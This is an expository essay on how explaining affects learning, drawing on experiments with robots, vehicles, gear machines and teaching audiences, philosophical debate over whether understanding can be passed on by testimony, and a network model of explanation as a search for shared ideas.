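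There are some reasons to doubt that the prompt "explain why this is a glorp" works simply by hinting that there is a rule to find. In the first experiment, 40 explainers and 46 describers cited either bodies or feet, so explainers were no more likely to find one of the two rules. In the later experiments, everybody knew in advance that they would have to classify robots. In the last one, Williams and Lombrozo also asked people to estimate the chance that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. Explainers put it at 38 per cent on average and the others at 42 per cent, so the prompt doesn't seem to have led people to believe that such a feature existed.

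In the last experiment, 23 of the 60 people who studied freely said afterwards that they had been trying, without a prompt, to explain why the robots were glorps or drents. Five of the 23 found the foot rule, compared with three of the other 37. This suggests that explaining helps even when it is the learner's own idea, although people who had found the rule may have been more likely to describe what they had done as explaining.

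These experiments tested a narrow kind of explanation. Pointy feet don't cause a robot to be a glorp, and the only sensible answer to "why is this a glorp?" was to name something glorps have in common. Asking for an explanation was therefore close to asking for a rule. Most explainers also failed to find the better rule, including 49 of the 75 in the first experiment.

Lombrozo has found a similar effect with more everyday material. Young children are bad at extracting the moral of a story. After a story meant to teach kindness to people who are different, they may conclude only that dogs should be nice to three-legged dogs. Lombrozo and her collaborators read stories to children, pausing to ask some of them why an event in the plot had happened, without giving feedback on their answers. They asked the other children yes-or-no questions about the same events. Nobody asked the children to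 find a moral until the end, but those who had explained the events were much more likely to state the general one.

### When explaining makes learning worse

If explaining makes people look for patterns, it should do harm when the pattern is bad. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tried to produce this harm in *Why does explaining help learning?* because it would help them decide between this theory and a rival one. The rival theory is that people who explain are simply more engaged, in that they pay more attention, are more motivated or spend more time on the task. If so, explaining should help with nearly any material.

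In one experiment, 240 people tried to learn two categories of vehicle, Dax and Kez, from lists of features. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised all ten colours could classify every vehicle correctly. Each vehicle also had a feature that fitted a theme. Daxes suited the Arctic, with features such as heavy insulation, and Kezzes suited the jungle. For half the participants, the theme gave the right category for all ten vehicles. For the other half, it was wrong for two, and the misleading features changed from round to round.

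In each round, participants saw all ten vehicles one at a time. They guessed each vehicle's category, then had seven seconds to study it with the correct label. During that time, some participants explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while others said whatever they were thinking. The experiment ended for each participant when they classified all ten correctly in a single round, or after 15 rounds.

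| | Explained, reliable theme | Thought aloud, reliable theme | Explained, misleading theme | Thought aloud, misleading theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got all ten right in one round | 93% | 88% | 48% | 75% |
| Average number of rounds | 6.9 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mentioned the theme afterwards | 62% | 43% | 28% | 10% |
| Mentioned the colours afterwards | 37% | 57% | 45% | 70% |

When the theme was reliable, explainers seemed to learn slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the theme was misleading, they did clearly worse. Fewer than half of them ever classified all the vehicles correctly, compared with three-quarters of those who thought aloud. Whether or not the theme was reliable, explainers were also more likely to mention it afterwards and less likely to mention the colours.

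The engagement theory does not easily explain this result. If explaining only made people pay more attention, explainers should have learned the colours at least as well as everyone else. A defender of the theory could say that explainers did pay more attention, but to the wrong feature. That may well be true, but the defender would still need to explain why explaining draws attention to themes rather than colours. On the subsumption account, it does so because the theme covers many vehicles and each colour covers only one.

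Williams and colleagues consider the objection that the result is unsurprising, since asking for an explanation tells people to look for a pattern. They reply that no earlier theory of explaining and learning had predicted the harm, and that participants could have responded in other ways, such as by citing the vehicle's colour to justify each answer. Their point about the theories is fair, but no group was simply told to look for patterns, so we can't tell whether explaining does anything more than that instruction would have done.

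Similar problems can arise outside the laboratory, wherever rules have many exceptions. Wylie and colleagues asked adults learning English to explain correct examples of grammar. The learners became better at stating the general rule but no better at applying it correctly, even though explaining took them considerably longer. Williams and Lombrozo speculate that the same tendency contributes to conspiracy theories, in which people find a pattern in events that have none, and to social stereotypes, in which they find one in a few unrepresentative cases.

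Explaining can also strengthen a wrong belief. Kuhn and Katz asked children to explain their predictions about what would affect an outcome, and many of these predictions were wrong. The children then did worse at basing claims on evidence than children who had made predictions without explaining them. The effect of explaining therefore depends on what the learner explains. In an earlier study by Robert Siegler, five-year-olds who explained why the correct answer was correct later solved more new problems than those who explained their own answers. This second group did no better than children who received feedback without explaining anything.

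### What explainers fail to remember

Searching for patterns may also make people take in less detail. In the first robot experiment, people who had described the robots were better than explainers at telling most of the original robots from similar new ones. The gap was clearest among people who had found neither rule, so it didn't arise because explainers had found the foot rule and stopped caring about the rest. But describing may itself help memory. When Williams and Lombrozo compared explaining with thinking aloud or free study, they found no reliable difference in what people remembered.

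The evidence that explaining has a drawback is stronger in young children. Legare and Lombrozo (2014), in *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, showed 95 children aged three to five a machine with five interlocking gears. Turning a crank made a fan spin, and some of the gears had decorative parts on top that did nothing. The experimenter demonstrated the machine, then either said "Let's look at this!" or asked, "Can you tell me how this works?" The children had 40 seconds to look or answer.

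The experimenter then secretly removed a gear. To test what the children had learned about how the machine worked, she asked them to choose a part that would make it work again. To test their memory for details that didn't affect how it worked, she asked them to choose a gear of the same colour as the missing one. Finally, she took the machine apart and asked the children to rebuild it. They received one point if the rebuilt machine would work and another if every decorative part was on the right gear. Each child therefore had two scores, each out of two, one for causal learning and one for detail.

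Children asked to explain averaged 1.04 for causal learning, compared with 0.49 for children who only looked. The explanation group scored lower for detail, averaging 0.46 compared with 0.89. This loss of detail appeared in three- and four-year-olds but not in five-year-olds.

Most of the loss came from the decorative parts. Among the children who only looked, 55 per cent put them all back correctly, compared with 21 per cent of the explanation group. For colour, the figures were 34 and 25 per cent, and a child guessing among the five gears would have been right 20 per cent of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that explaining made younger children worse at remembering which decoration went where, but it shows little about colour, which hardly anyone remembered.

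Like the vehicle experiment, this one counts against the idea that explaining merely makes people pay more attention, because a more attentive child should have done better on both scores. But it points to a somewhat different alternative, since the children were looking for how the machine worked, whereas the adults with the robots were looking for what several objects had in common. Legare and Lombrozo connect the two results by proposing that people judge explanations to be better when they cite causal mechanisms or broad generalisations, and that trying to explain directs learners towards both.

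The question "how does this work?" could have directed the children's attention to a particular aspect of the machine. In a second study, with 87 children aged three to six, the experimenter therefore asked some to explain the machine and others to describe it. The two groups gave explanations about equally often, possibly because young children don't distinguish between the two requests. Legare and Lombrozo therefore compared the 38 children who had given an explanation with the 49 who had said something else. The explainers averaged 1.71 for causal learning and the others 0.80, but their scores for detail did not differ reliably. When the children built a new machine from new parts, 32 of the 38 explainers made one that worked in the same way, compared with 27 of the other 49.

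Every child in this comparison was asked to talk about the machine, so talking alone can't account for the difference. But the children weren't assigned to explain or not explain, and a child who already understood the gears would have found it easier both to explain them and to build a new machine. The first study is better evidence that explaining causes the learning.

### Can a failed explanation still teach?

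Inference to the best explanation, the form of abduction that Harman named, treats the quality of an explanation as a reason to believe it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reversed the phrase to "explaining for the best inference". They mean that people benefit from trying to explain because of what they can learn or infer as a result, and that they may benefit even if their explanation is wrong. Suppose Ruth is wrong and a faulty thermostat thawed her food. In trying to explain the thawing, she still worked out correctly when the power came back, which could help her decide whether the milk in the fridge is safe to drink.

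People who try to explain how a zip works and can't do it learn that they understand it less well than they thought, which is known as the illusion of explanatory depth. The robot experiments show a less obvious effect of failing to find an explanation. Explainers used more general terms for the robots' colours as well as their feet, such as "warm" colours, although no colour pattern separated glorps from drents. They found no explanation in the colours, but they had considered the robots in a way that would have helped them find one if it had existed.

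The vehicle experiment shows that trying to explain doesn't always leave people better off. Participants with the misleading theme found an explanation that was right for most of the vehicles, and it made them worse at the task. The children in Kuhn and Katz's study had the same trouble with their predictions. Explaining for the best inference is therefore more plausible as a claim about what usually happens than about every attempt. How often it holds depends on how often the world contains the kind of pattern explainers look for.

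In Legare and Lombrozo's first study, ten of the 48 children who were asked to explain the machine never did so, and instead described it, asked questions or said nothing useful. They averaged 0.40 for causal learning, slightly below the 0.49 of the children who had only looked, and far below the 1.21 of those who did explain. Ten children are too few to conclude much from, and six of them were three-year-olds, who did worse in general. Some of the ten may not have tried to explain the machine at all. But the result doesn't support the idea that asking someone to explain is enough to improve their learning.

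### How large is the effect?

The most comprehensive estimate comes from *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 69 comparisons from 64 research reports. In each comparison, learners were prompted to explain while studying or solving problems. The average effect (Hedges' g) was 0.55, meaning that the difference between the groups' average scores was 0.55 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with prompts does better than about 71 per cent of learners without them. Students in these studies usually wrote their explanations, and only a few studies had them speak, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

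The average conceals a good deal of variation. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, lists the effects that Bisra and colleagues found for different prompts and tasks. Some of them are:

| | Effect (g) | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to conceptualise the material | 0.87 | 13 |
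| Prompts to explain it | 0.68 | 12 |
| Prompts to justify an answer or step | 0.42 | 20 |
| Prompts to reflect on one's own understanding | 0.19 | 3 |
| Explaining while studying a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Explaining while solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |

The small figure for prompts about the learner's own understanding is interesting because noticing gaps is one way explaining is supposed to help. Learners may gain little from noticing a gap unless they also fill it. But the figure comes from only three comparisons and could easily be due to chance. The larger groups also differ in subjects, tests and students as well as in the prompt, so we can't conclude that a teacher who replaced "justify your answer" with "explain the idea" would double the benefit.

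Explaining also takes time that students could spend studying in other ways. Larsen, Butler and Roediger followed medical students for six months after they had studied a topic. Students who explained the material to themselves remembered more than students who only studied it, but students who took repeated tests remembered a good deal more. Those who did both remembered slightly more than those who only took tests, but that difference was not reliable.

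Retention is a weak point in the evidence more generally. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, combined the results for mathematics alone. On tests given immediately afterwards, they found small to moderate improvements in students' grasp of concepts, use of procedures and ability to transfer those procedures to new problems. They found much less evidence that the benefits last or that they appear in ordinary classrooms. The immediate effects were larger when students had help in producing good explanations. That would make sense if, as the results from the children with the gears suggest, students learn from the explanation itself rather than from being asked for one.

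Modrek and Lombrozo looked for benefits over a longer period. In their first study, 127 New York pupils aged 10 to 12 examined data on astronauts to find out which factors, such as fitness or family size, affected the astronauts' performance. An interviewer asked the pupils how they had reached each conclusion. Pupils could earn up to three points: one for giving a justification, one for referring to the data, and one for using the data correctly and consistently. Those with more points did better in state mathematics and English tests the following year, even after Modrek and Lombrozo adjusted for their earlier test results. The relationship was modest. In predicting the later English result, the explanation score had a standardised weight of 0.13, compared with 0.66 for the earlier English result.

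Their second study used questionnaires from 20,384 tenth-graders, who are mostly about 15. Students' reports of their own explaining again predicted their later scores in both mathematics and English. To account for the link with both subjects, Modrek and Lombrozo suggest that students who explain develop a general skill of monitoring their own learning. But the researchers did not make some students explain more than others in either study. Two of the three points in the astronaut task were for using evidence, so a high score may reflect careful reasoning in general, which would help a student in any test. To find out whether explaining caused the higher scores, researchers would have to train some students to explain and compare their results with those of other students a year or more later.

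## Does explaining teach the explainer more when someone is listening?

Omar hadn't said a word when Ruth worked out that her power had come back shortly before three. He gave her no information, but she might not have worked it out if she had told the same story to an empty kitchen.

In its simplest form, the internal account predicts that a listener should add little, because people learn from explaining by drawing inferences and looking for patterns. The social account predicts that people explain better, and so learn more, when they have a listener, even an imaginary one. This is plausible because someone talking to herself can skip any step she thinks she understands, and adults tend to give longer, more detailed and better justified explanations to other people than to themselves.

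Most experiments on self-explanation can't distinguish between these predictions. Learners produced the explanations themselves, but in nearly all the early experiments someone, usually the experimenter, was there to hear them. Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert (*Learning from explaining*, 2007) pointed this out and directly compared explaining to oneself with explaining to a listener.

### Mothers who only listen

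They showed 54 children aged four and five a row of six toy bugs in a repeating pattern, such as one green grasshopper and two blue spiders, and asked which bug came next. Each child tried six patterns and heard the right answer after each one. A third of the children then repeated the answer into a tape recorder. Another third explained to themselves, also into the recorder, how to work it out, while the experimenter turned away and looked busy. The rest explained it to their mothers, who had agreed to listen without helping. (Three mothers couldn't resist, and the researchers left their children out of the results.)

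The children then solved two more patterns of the same kind and two in which the missing bug was fifth in the row instead of last, so a rule like "repeat the first bug" no longer worked. The table gives the percentage of answers with both the right bug and the right colour.

| | Repeated the answer | Explained to themselves | Explained to their mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of pattern | 42% | 72% | 75% |
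| New kind of pattern | 19% | 39% | 64% |

Having a listener made almost no difference on familiar patterns (d = 0.11, on much the same scale as g), but on new patterns the children who had explained to their mothers did considerably better than those who had explained to themselves (d = 0.70).

This is the best-known evidence that an audience matters, but it comes from a small experiment. With 18 children in each group and two new patterns per child, the gap between 39 and 64 per cent is nine answers out of 36, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The children who explained to themselves also had an audience of sorts, since they knew they were making a tape to take home. The listener was always the child's mother, who offered encouragement as well as attention, so a stranger might not have had the same effect.

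It isn't clear what the mothers' presence changed. Children who mentioned the pattern more often in their explanations did better afterwards. Those talking to their mothers mentioned it in 61 per cent of explanations, compared with 43 per cent for those talking to themselves. This difference would explain the result, but it could have been due to chance.

### Other comparisons disagree

Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, reviews several similar experiments with older learners. Coleman, Brown and Rivkin had students study a scientific text and then explain it either to a partner or to themselves. Those who explained it to a partner did better on new problems. Chase and colleagues had some students teach an animated character in educational software, while others treated the character as an avatar of themselves. Those who taught it learned more.

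But Bargh and Schul found that students who taught someone face to face learned no more than students who thought aloud. Rod Roscoe and Michelene Chi even found that students learned more by explaining to themselves than by explaining to an imaginary student on video. Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021), in *Learning by writing explanations*, put the difference at d = 1.86, which is very large for a study of learning. They suspect that timing was partly responsible, because the self-explainers talked throughout their studying, while the video group had one chance to explain at the end. Students in the same experiment who tutored a real person learned about as much as the self-explainers.

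Kobayashi noticed a difference between the studies that might account for their conflicting results. In the three that found a benefit from an audience (he includes the one with the mothers), learners knew or could expect that they would have to explain. In the two that didn't, learners hadn't been told this before they studied. An audience may therefore help mainly by changing how people prepare.

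### Expecting to teach

To test this, researchers have to separate the expectation of teaching from the teaching itself. Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer did this with a lesson on the Doppler effect, which makes a siren's pitch drop as an ambulance passes. Some college students studied the lesson expecting a test, while others expected to teach it. Some of the second group then recorded a short video lecture for an imaginary student who knew nothing about the subject.

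Fiorella (2023) reports in *Learning by Teaching* that students who had prepared to teach a lesson understood it better on an immediate test, whether or not they had then taught it. On a delayed test, preparing alone no longer helped, and the students who had taught did best. Fiorella and Mayer (2014), in *Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching*, likewise report that preparing and then teaching led to the most long-term learning.

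Other experiments don't all show the same pattern. Guerrero and Wiley found that preparing to teach helped students on a delayed test even if they never taught, according to Tech & Learning's *When Students Prepare to Teach, They Learn Better*, which reports more than 400 students across two experiments. Alexander Renkl found no benefit from preparing to teach probability problems, possibly because the prospect of teaching made his students anxious. *Effects of creating video-based modeling examples on learning* (Hoogerheide, Loyens and van Gog, 2014) found that intending to explain a text helped university students learn it but did not help secondary school students.

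Kobayashi combined 28 studies in *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2019). Compared with ordinary study, preparing to teach had an average effect of g = 0.35, and preparing and then teaching had one of 0.56. He later split the results, with some added data, by whether students taught face to face or indirectly, such as on video or in writing:

| Compared with studying without expecting to teach | Effect (g) | Number of comparisons |
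|---|---|---|
| Expected to teach indirectly | 0.27 | 18 |
| Expected to teach face to face | 0.50 | 10 |
| Expected to teach indirectly, and did | 0.48 | 12 |
| Expected to teach face to face, and did | 0.84 | 4 |

A larger analysis, Kobayashi's *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (2024), supports his view that preparation is important. It covers 39 studies. Teaching had an effect of 0.48 when students had studied expecting to teach, and practically none (−0.02) when they had not. Students who prepared and taught also did better than students who only prepared (g = 0.38, from 14 studies), so preparation wasn't the whole benefit.

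These averages support the social account less than they seem to, because most of the comparison groups did not explain anything. A student who explains the Doppler effect to an imaginary student is both explaining and addressing someone, while a student rereading the text does neither. Prompts to explain to oneself had an average effect of 0.55 in the analysis by Bisra and colleagues, almost the same as Kobayashi's 0.56 for preparing and teaching. The two figures come from different experiments with different tests, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they give no sign that having an audience adds a large benefit.

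The results on preparing to teach are better evidence for the social account. Students who expect to teach learn somewhat more than students who expect a test, even before they have explained anything to anyone. Expecting a listener seems to change how they read. In the experiments Fiorella reviews, they organised the material better and remembered more of the main ideas.

### Talking to a camera

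If an imaginary audience is enough to help students learn, explaining to it in writing should help about as much as explaining aloud. Hoogerheide, Deijkers and colleagues (2016), in *Gaining from explaining*, tested this with a text on logical reasoning. Among the 123 students in their first experiment, those who wrote an explanation for a complete beginner learned no more than those who reread the text.

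The second experiment, with 129 students, added a group who explained the text to a webcam. All three groups had six minutes. On tests marked out of 56, taken immediately and later, the video group averaged 25.3, the writers 23.5 and the rereaders 22.0. The video group reliably outperformed the rereaders (d = 0.43), but the writers did not (d = 0.19). No group did better than the others on a harder kind of logic problem that tested transfer.

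Hoogerheide and colleagues suggest that a camera gives people a stronger feeling of talking to somebody, which psychologists call social presence. Words such as "you" and "we" made up 5.4 per cent of the video explanations and 2.2 per cent of the written ones. But the video group did not do reliably better than the writers, so the experiment doesn't establish that speaking is better than writing. The writers also felt very short of time. When asked whether they had enough, they gave an average rating of 2.9 out of 9, compared with 7.1 for the video group. No group talked aloud to themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the imaginary listener from the effect of talking.

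Lachner and colleagues did include self-explanation, though only in writing. In their first experiment, with 147 participants, neither kind of explaining helped. In the second, with 50, writing an explanation for oneself led to better transfer than writing one for an imaginary student, which is the opposite of the result with the mothers.

Explainers sometimes learn more when their audience is less noticeable. In *Improving Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Interaction as a Generative Learning Activity* (Wang, Cheng and Mayer, 2023), students prepared a short lesson on how signals pass between nerve cells. According to EdCentral's *The benefit of learning by teaching*, the 96 students taught it to a camera, to one person in the room or to a group of seven, and the live audiences gave no feedback. Learning and the Brain's *“Teaching” Helps Students Learn* reports that students who taught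 to the camera gave much fuller explanations, remembered more an hour later and did better on new questions. They also felt less stress.

This seems to contradict Kobayashi's larger effects for face-to-face teaching. One possible reason is that a silent audience makes people nervous without helping them. But a conference poster from April 2026, *Explaining to the Bored Audience Promotes Learning-by-Teaching*, complicates this explanation. In an experiment with 138 college students, a friendly audience reduced anxiety but increased mental load, and, as the title indicates, the bored audience promoted learning.

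Recent studies also suggest that the effect depends on the person. Russ, Sibley and colleagues (2025), in *Does distributing non-interactive teaching contribute to learning?*, found that teaching without an interacting audience worked in secondary school physics lessons, but that students' work ethic and confidence in their academic ability mattered. Waldeyer, Hoogerheide and Roelle (2025), in *Learning by explaining through digital devices*, found that less extraverted learners gained more from explaining to an imaginary listener, while more extraverted learners gained more from rereading. Rereading was also better for surface knowledge, much as the children who only looked at the gear machine were better at remembering its decorations.

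### Building knowledge and telling it

Roscoe and Chi's work on tutoring suggests why the results vary so much. In what Roscoe and Chi call knowledge-building, tutors draw new inferences, connect the material to what they already know, check their own understanding and repair the gaps they find. Without help, tutors tend to just restate or summarise the material, which Roscoe and Chi call knowledge-telling.

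A student teaching someone about the heart could repeat from her textbook that a wall divides it, or she could try to work out what the wall is for. She has a listener in both cases, but she learns something only by working out the wall's purpose.

On this view, an audience helps when it leads the explainer to build knowledge and does little when she merely recites. This fits Roscoe and Chi's own experiment, in which self-explanations contained more elaboration than explanations for an imaginary student. It also fits Fukaya's finding that preparing to teach helped only students who were inclined to connect the material with what they already knew. Instructors can also encourage knowledge-building. When Fiorella and Kuhlmann asked students to draw while explaining the respiratory system on video, the students elaborated more and, a week later, did better than students who had only explained.

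An audience may even encourage people to recite. *Social audiences can disrupt learning by teaching* (Herberg, Levin and Saylor, 2011) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of rings between three poles, one ring at a time, without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Participants solved it with three rings, then demonstrated the solution to a picture of either a young man or a computer, imagining that the man or computer was in the room. Then they tried the puzzle with four rings.

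In the first experiment, with 44 people, those who had demonstrated to the man needed more moves to solve the harder puzzle than those who had demonstrated to the computer. In the second, with 40, the researchers told everyone the best first move. The two groups needed similar numbers of moves, but those who had demonstrated to the man took longer. In both experiments, participants pointed at the rings and poles about three times as often for the man as for the computer, and those who pointed more tended to do worse afterwards. Pointing in response to a beep, with no audience, did not worsen performance. Herberg and colleagues conclude that working out what another person needs to see uses up attention that could have gone into understanding the puzzle.

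The researchers had told participants not to use language, so they could show which ring to move but couldn't say why. The experiment therefore tested something close to pure knowledge-telling. It shows that attending to a listener can have drawbacks, but it gives little reason to think that an audience interferes with explaining in words.

Classroom studies also suggest that the quality of explanations matters. The educational psychologist Noreen Webb reviewed studies of pupils working in small groups and found that giving elaborate explanations went with higher achievement, while receiving them mostly did not. Explaining may have taught the explainers, but, as with Chi's physics students, able pupils may simply have more explanations to give, while pupils who are stuck receive them. Adjusting for earlier test scores would only partly solve this problem, because a usually weak pupil who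 happened to follow this week's lesson would both explain it well and do well in the test. Such studies also can't compare explaining to others with explaining to oneself, because observers can't hear what pupils silently explain to themselves.

### Time, memory, nerves and questions

Explaining to someone changes several things at once, and any of them might produce the benefit. The simplest is the time spent learning. Hoogerheide and colleagues gave all their groups the same number of minutes, so extra time can't explain why the video group beat the rereaders. It may explain some of the other results, since the students who taught the animated character spent longer on learning activities than those who used it as an avatar. A teacher might welcome the extra effort whatever the reason, but it would mean that the audience affected the students' motivation and not necessarily how they explained.

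Another possibility is that explaining makes people recall what they have studied, which strengthens memory by itself. Koh and colleagues repeated the Doppler lesson with some students teaching from memory and others teaching with notes. On a delayed test, the students who had used notes did worse than both those who had taught from memory and those who had recalled the lesson without teaching anyone. So recall probably accounts for a good part of the benefit in experiments like this. It can't account for all of it, since other studies have found that explaining from memory works better than free recall. It also doesn't explain why the children did better with their mothers, because the children could still see the bugs as they talked.

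Being watched also makes people more alert. Hoogerheide, Renkl and colleagues found in *Enhancing Example-Based Learning* that teaching on video increased arousal and improved problem-solving, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. Psychologists have long thought that moderate arousal helps performance and too much harms it. This could explain why a camera helped while a silent audience of seven did harm. But a theory that allows arousal to either help or harm will fit almost any result, unless researchers specify in advance how much is too much.

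A real listener can also ask questions. In Roscoe and Chi's experiment, students who tutored someone and answered questions learned more than those who lectured to a camera, and they did more knowledge-building when the question required an inference. Kobayashi found in a later experiment that adding a question-and-answer session improved learning beyond teaching alone. Questions can't be essential, since the mothers only listened and their children still benefited. But an imaginary audience can't ask about something the explainer has overlooked. Ruth noticed what her oven clock implied without help, but if she hadn't, Omar could have asked her when the power came back.

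## Can understanding be handed from one person to another?

Miller describes explaining as a transfer of knowledge. The word "transfer" suggests that the explainer passes on something they have, and the listener then has it too. That is a fair description of giving someone a phone number, but it may not fit understanding.

Suppose a footbridge collapses while a crowd is crossing it, and an engineer tells a town councillor that it fell because of resonance. The councillor has good reason to trust her, and he can correctly tell a journalist why the bridge fell. But the town has eleven other bridges, and he can't say which of them might collapse for the same reason. To do that, he would have to know that a bridge naturally sways at a certain rhythm, and that when footsteps match that rhythm, each push adds to the last. He could then ask which of the other bridges sway at about walking pace.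 Until then he has knowledge without understanding, as Omar would if he could only repeat that there had been a power cut.

### What the hearer has to do

Many philosophers think that testimony, or taking someone's word for something, can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, traces the idea back to Plato's discussion of a jury that reaches the correct verdict on hearsay. Plato denies that the jurors have *epistēmē*, which many translators render as "understanding".

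Linda Zagzebski gave a well-known modern version of this view in 2008. She argues that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, but the student has to do the work of understanding herself. Alison Hills agrees, and breaks that work down into six abilities. Someone who understands why the bridge fell can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer the collapse from the resonance and work back from the collapse to the resonance, and she can do both for similar cases. The councillor can name resonance as the cause of this collapse, but he can't make these inferences about similar cases.

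Duncan Pritchard's example is a father whose house has burned down because of faulty wiring. He tells his young son the cause, but the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down. The argument behind such examples runs roughly as follows:

To understand why something happened, a person must grasp for herself how it depended on other things. So nobody can give her that understanding just by telling her things.

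Hazlett points out that the second step applies equally to knowledge, since nobody can believe something on another person's behalf. A hearer has to work out what the speaker means, have the concepts to make sense of it, and judge whether to trust the speaker, which may be hard work with a difficult expert. If testimony can pass on knowledge despite requiring this effort from the hearer, the effort alone can't stop it from passing on understanding.

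Understanding can also be easy to gain. In another of Hazlett's examples, someone comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog chewing a scrap of it, and she understands at once why the pillow is destroyed.

### When the hearer already has the background

*Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2015) uses examples of this kind to argue that understanding can be handed from one person to another. Anyone who has played a simple video game can understand how to play Pong from the instruction to move the paddle and hit the square. Other explanations are easy only for people with the right experience. A boxer who has fought right-handed opponents for years may need only one sentence about left-handers, that she should counter the left hand instead of the right. Because she already understands how a fight works, she understands the new fact as soon as she hears it. A beginner who hears the same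 sentence may still need months of practice.

One could also argue that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so testimony should be able to pass it on like any other kind. *Understanding and Knowing* (Sliwa 2014) explains understanding in terms of knowledge, and *What's the Point of Understanding?* (Hannon 2019) lists Sliwa with Boyd among those who think testimony can transmit understanding. But Boyd notes that this argument is incomplete, because there may be kinds of knowledge that testimony can't pass on. Some philosophers say this of moral knowledge. Greco even thinks the view that understanding is knowledge of causes makes the problem worse, because if understanding were only that, it is hard to see why telling people the causes would ever fail to give them understanding.

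Hazlett questions whether the boy in the burned house knows why it burned down without understanding why. The boy might say that he knows the wiring was the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned down. Or he might say that he understands why it burned down, because of the wiring, but doesn't get how the fire started. Hills thinks most people would find it natural to say that someone knows why something happened but doesn't understand why. Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test this. Whichever words people prefer, the boy still can't say whether replacing the curtains would have made the house safer.

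Both sides accept that hearers must grasp an explanation for themselves, and Boyd doesn't claim that anyone can learn quantum mechanics from a sentence. The dispute depends on an unstated premise, that grasping always takes more work than following the words. Boyd's boxer is a good counterexample, and so is an engineer in the next town who hears the word "resonance" on the phone and starts checking her own bridges. But the premise is true for the councillor, who is the one who needs the explanation.

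Zagzebski could reply that the second engineer already had the necessary grasp and the phone call supplied only a missing fact, so the understanding was not transmitted. Boyd would answer that knowledge also depends on concepts the hearer already has, and nobody concludes from this that testimony can't transmit knowledge. They seem to disagree mostly about what to call "transmission". They can agree that after hearing the same sentence, one person can check bridges and another can only repeat it, which would be odd if the sentence contained the understanding.

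Hannon's main proposal is that we say someone "understands" chiefly to pick out people who can give us explanations. This could be why people want a separate word for what the councillor lacks. The councillor can pass on the engineer's sentence, but he would be a poor person to send someone to with a further question.

### Explaining is more than telling

Much of the argument so far has assumed that a speaker states a fact and a hearer believes it. Hazlett calls this an overly simple model of testimony. Explainers also use comparisons, answer questions and ask their own. Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb that goes off under a table, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't. A father asked whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert might say instead that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting. This gives his listener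 a better idea of her than either label would.

Hazlett argues that such exchanges can still be testimony. He gives three signs that a listener is relying on a speaker's word. The listener would drop the belief if the speaker turned out not to be credible, can refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and can blame the speaker if the belief is wrong. He argues that all three can hold when the listener gets her understanding from the speaker's explanation.

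This seems right for only part of what a good explanation gives. Suppose the engineer compares the bridge to a child's swing, which goes higher if someone pushes it at the right moment, and the councillor understands the comparison. If he later discovers that she is a fraud, he should stop believing that this bridge fell because of resonance. But he has no reason to stop believing that well-timed pushes make a swing go higher, because he can check that in any playground. He needs to rely on her word less as he grasps more of the explanation.

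### Finding something both people know

The swing helps only if the engineer thinks of it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explaining as a search for this kind of shared idea. It represents each person's knowledge as a network of ideas, with lines between those that fit together. The explainer has to find an idea that both people have, then a path through her own network from that idea to the one she wants to explain.

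Here are two small networks for the bridge:

| Idea | Engineer has it | Councillor has it |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance (to be explained) | yes | no |
| Natural frequency | yes | no |
| Damping | yes | no |
| Stiffness | yes | no |
| Sine waves | yes | no |
| A child's swing | yes | yes |
| The council's budget | no | yes |

In the simplest version of the model, every idea in the explainer's network is linked to every other. The engineer says "resonance", which means nothing to the councillor, and then tries her other five ideas one by one in random order. When she reaches the swing, she can connect it to resonance, and the explanation succeeds. The average number of attempts this takes is:

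> Expected attempts = N_R ÷ (N_K + 1)

N_R is the number of ideas in the explainer's network, including the one to be explained, and N_K is the number that both people have. Here the engineer needs 6 ÷ 2 = 3 attempts on average. With time for only two, she has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the swing. If the councillor also knew about stiffness, the average would fall to two attempts, and the engineer's chance of succeeding within two would rise to 70 per cent.

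With 300 ideas, the average is about 27 attempts if the listener shares ten of them, and 150 if the listener shares only one. In Truong and colleagues' formula, the first few shared ideas save the most time, and each further one saves less. The formula has no threshold, although they write that the time needed drops sharply once the overlap passes one.

The engineer may also have good reason to give up early. Suppose a successful explanation is worth 10 to the two of them together, and each attempt takes time and effort they value at 3. The engineer doesn't know how many of her five remaining ideas the councillor shares, and considers every number from none to five equally likely. Her first attempt has a one in two chance of working, so it is worth 5. If it fails, she should suspect that they share fewer ideas than she had expected. Her second attempt has a one in three chance and is worth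 about 3.3, still slightly more than the 3 it takes. Her third would have a one in four chance and be worth only 2.5, so she stops after two failures, even though she may not have tried the swing yet.

Both people in this example are honest, willing and clear, and they share the idea they need. The explanation still fails because finding that idea would take longer than seems worthwhile. This is the model's main result, and it corrects the common assumption that an explanation will work as long as two people have enough knowledge in common.

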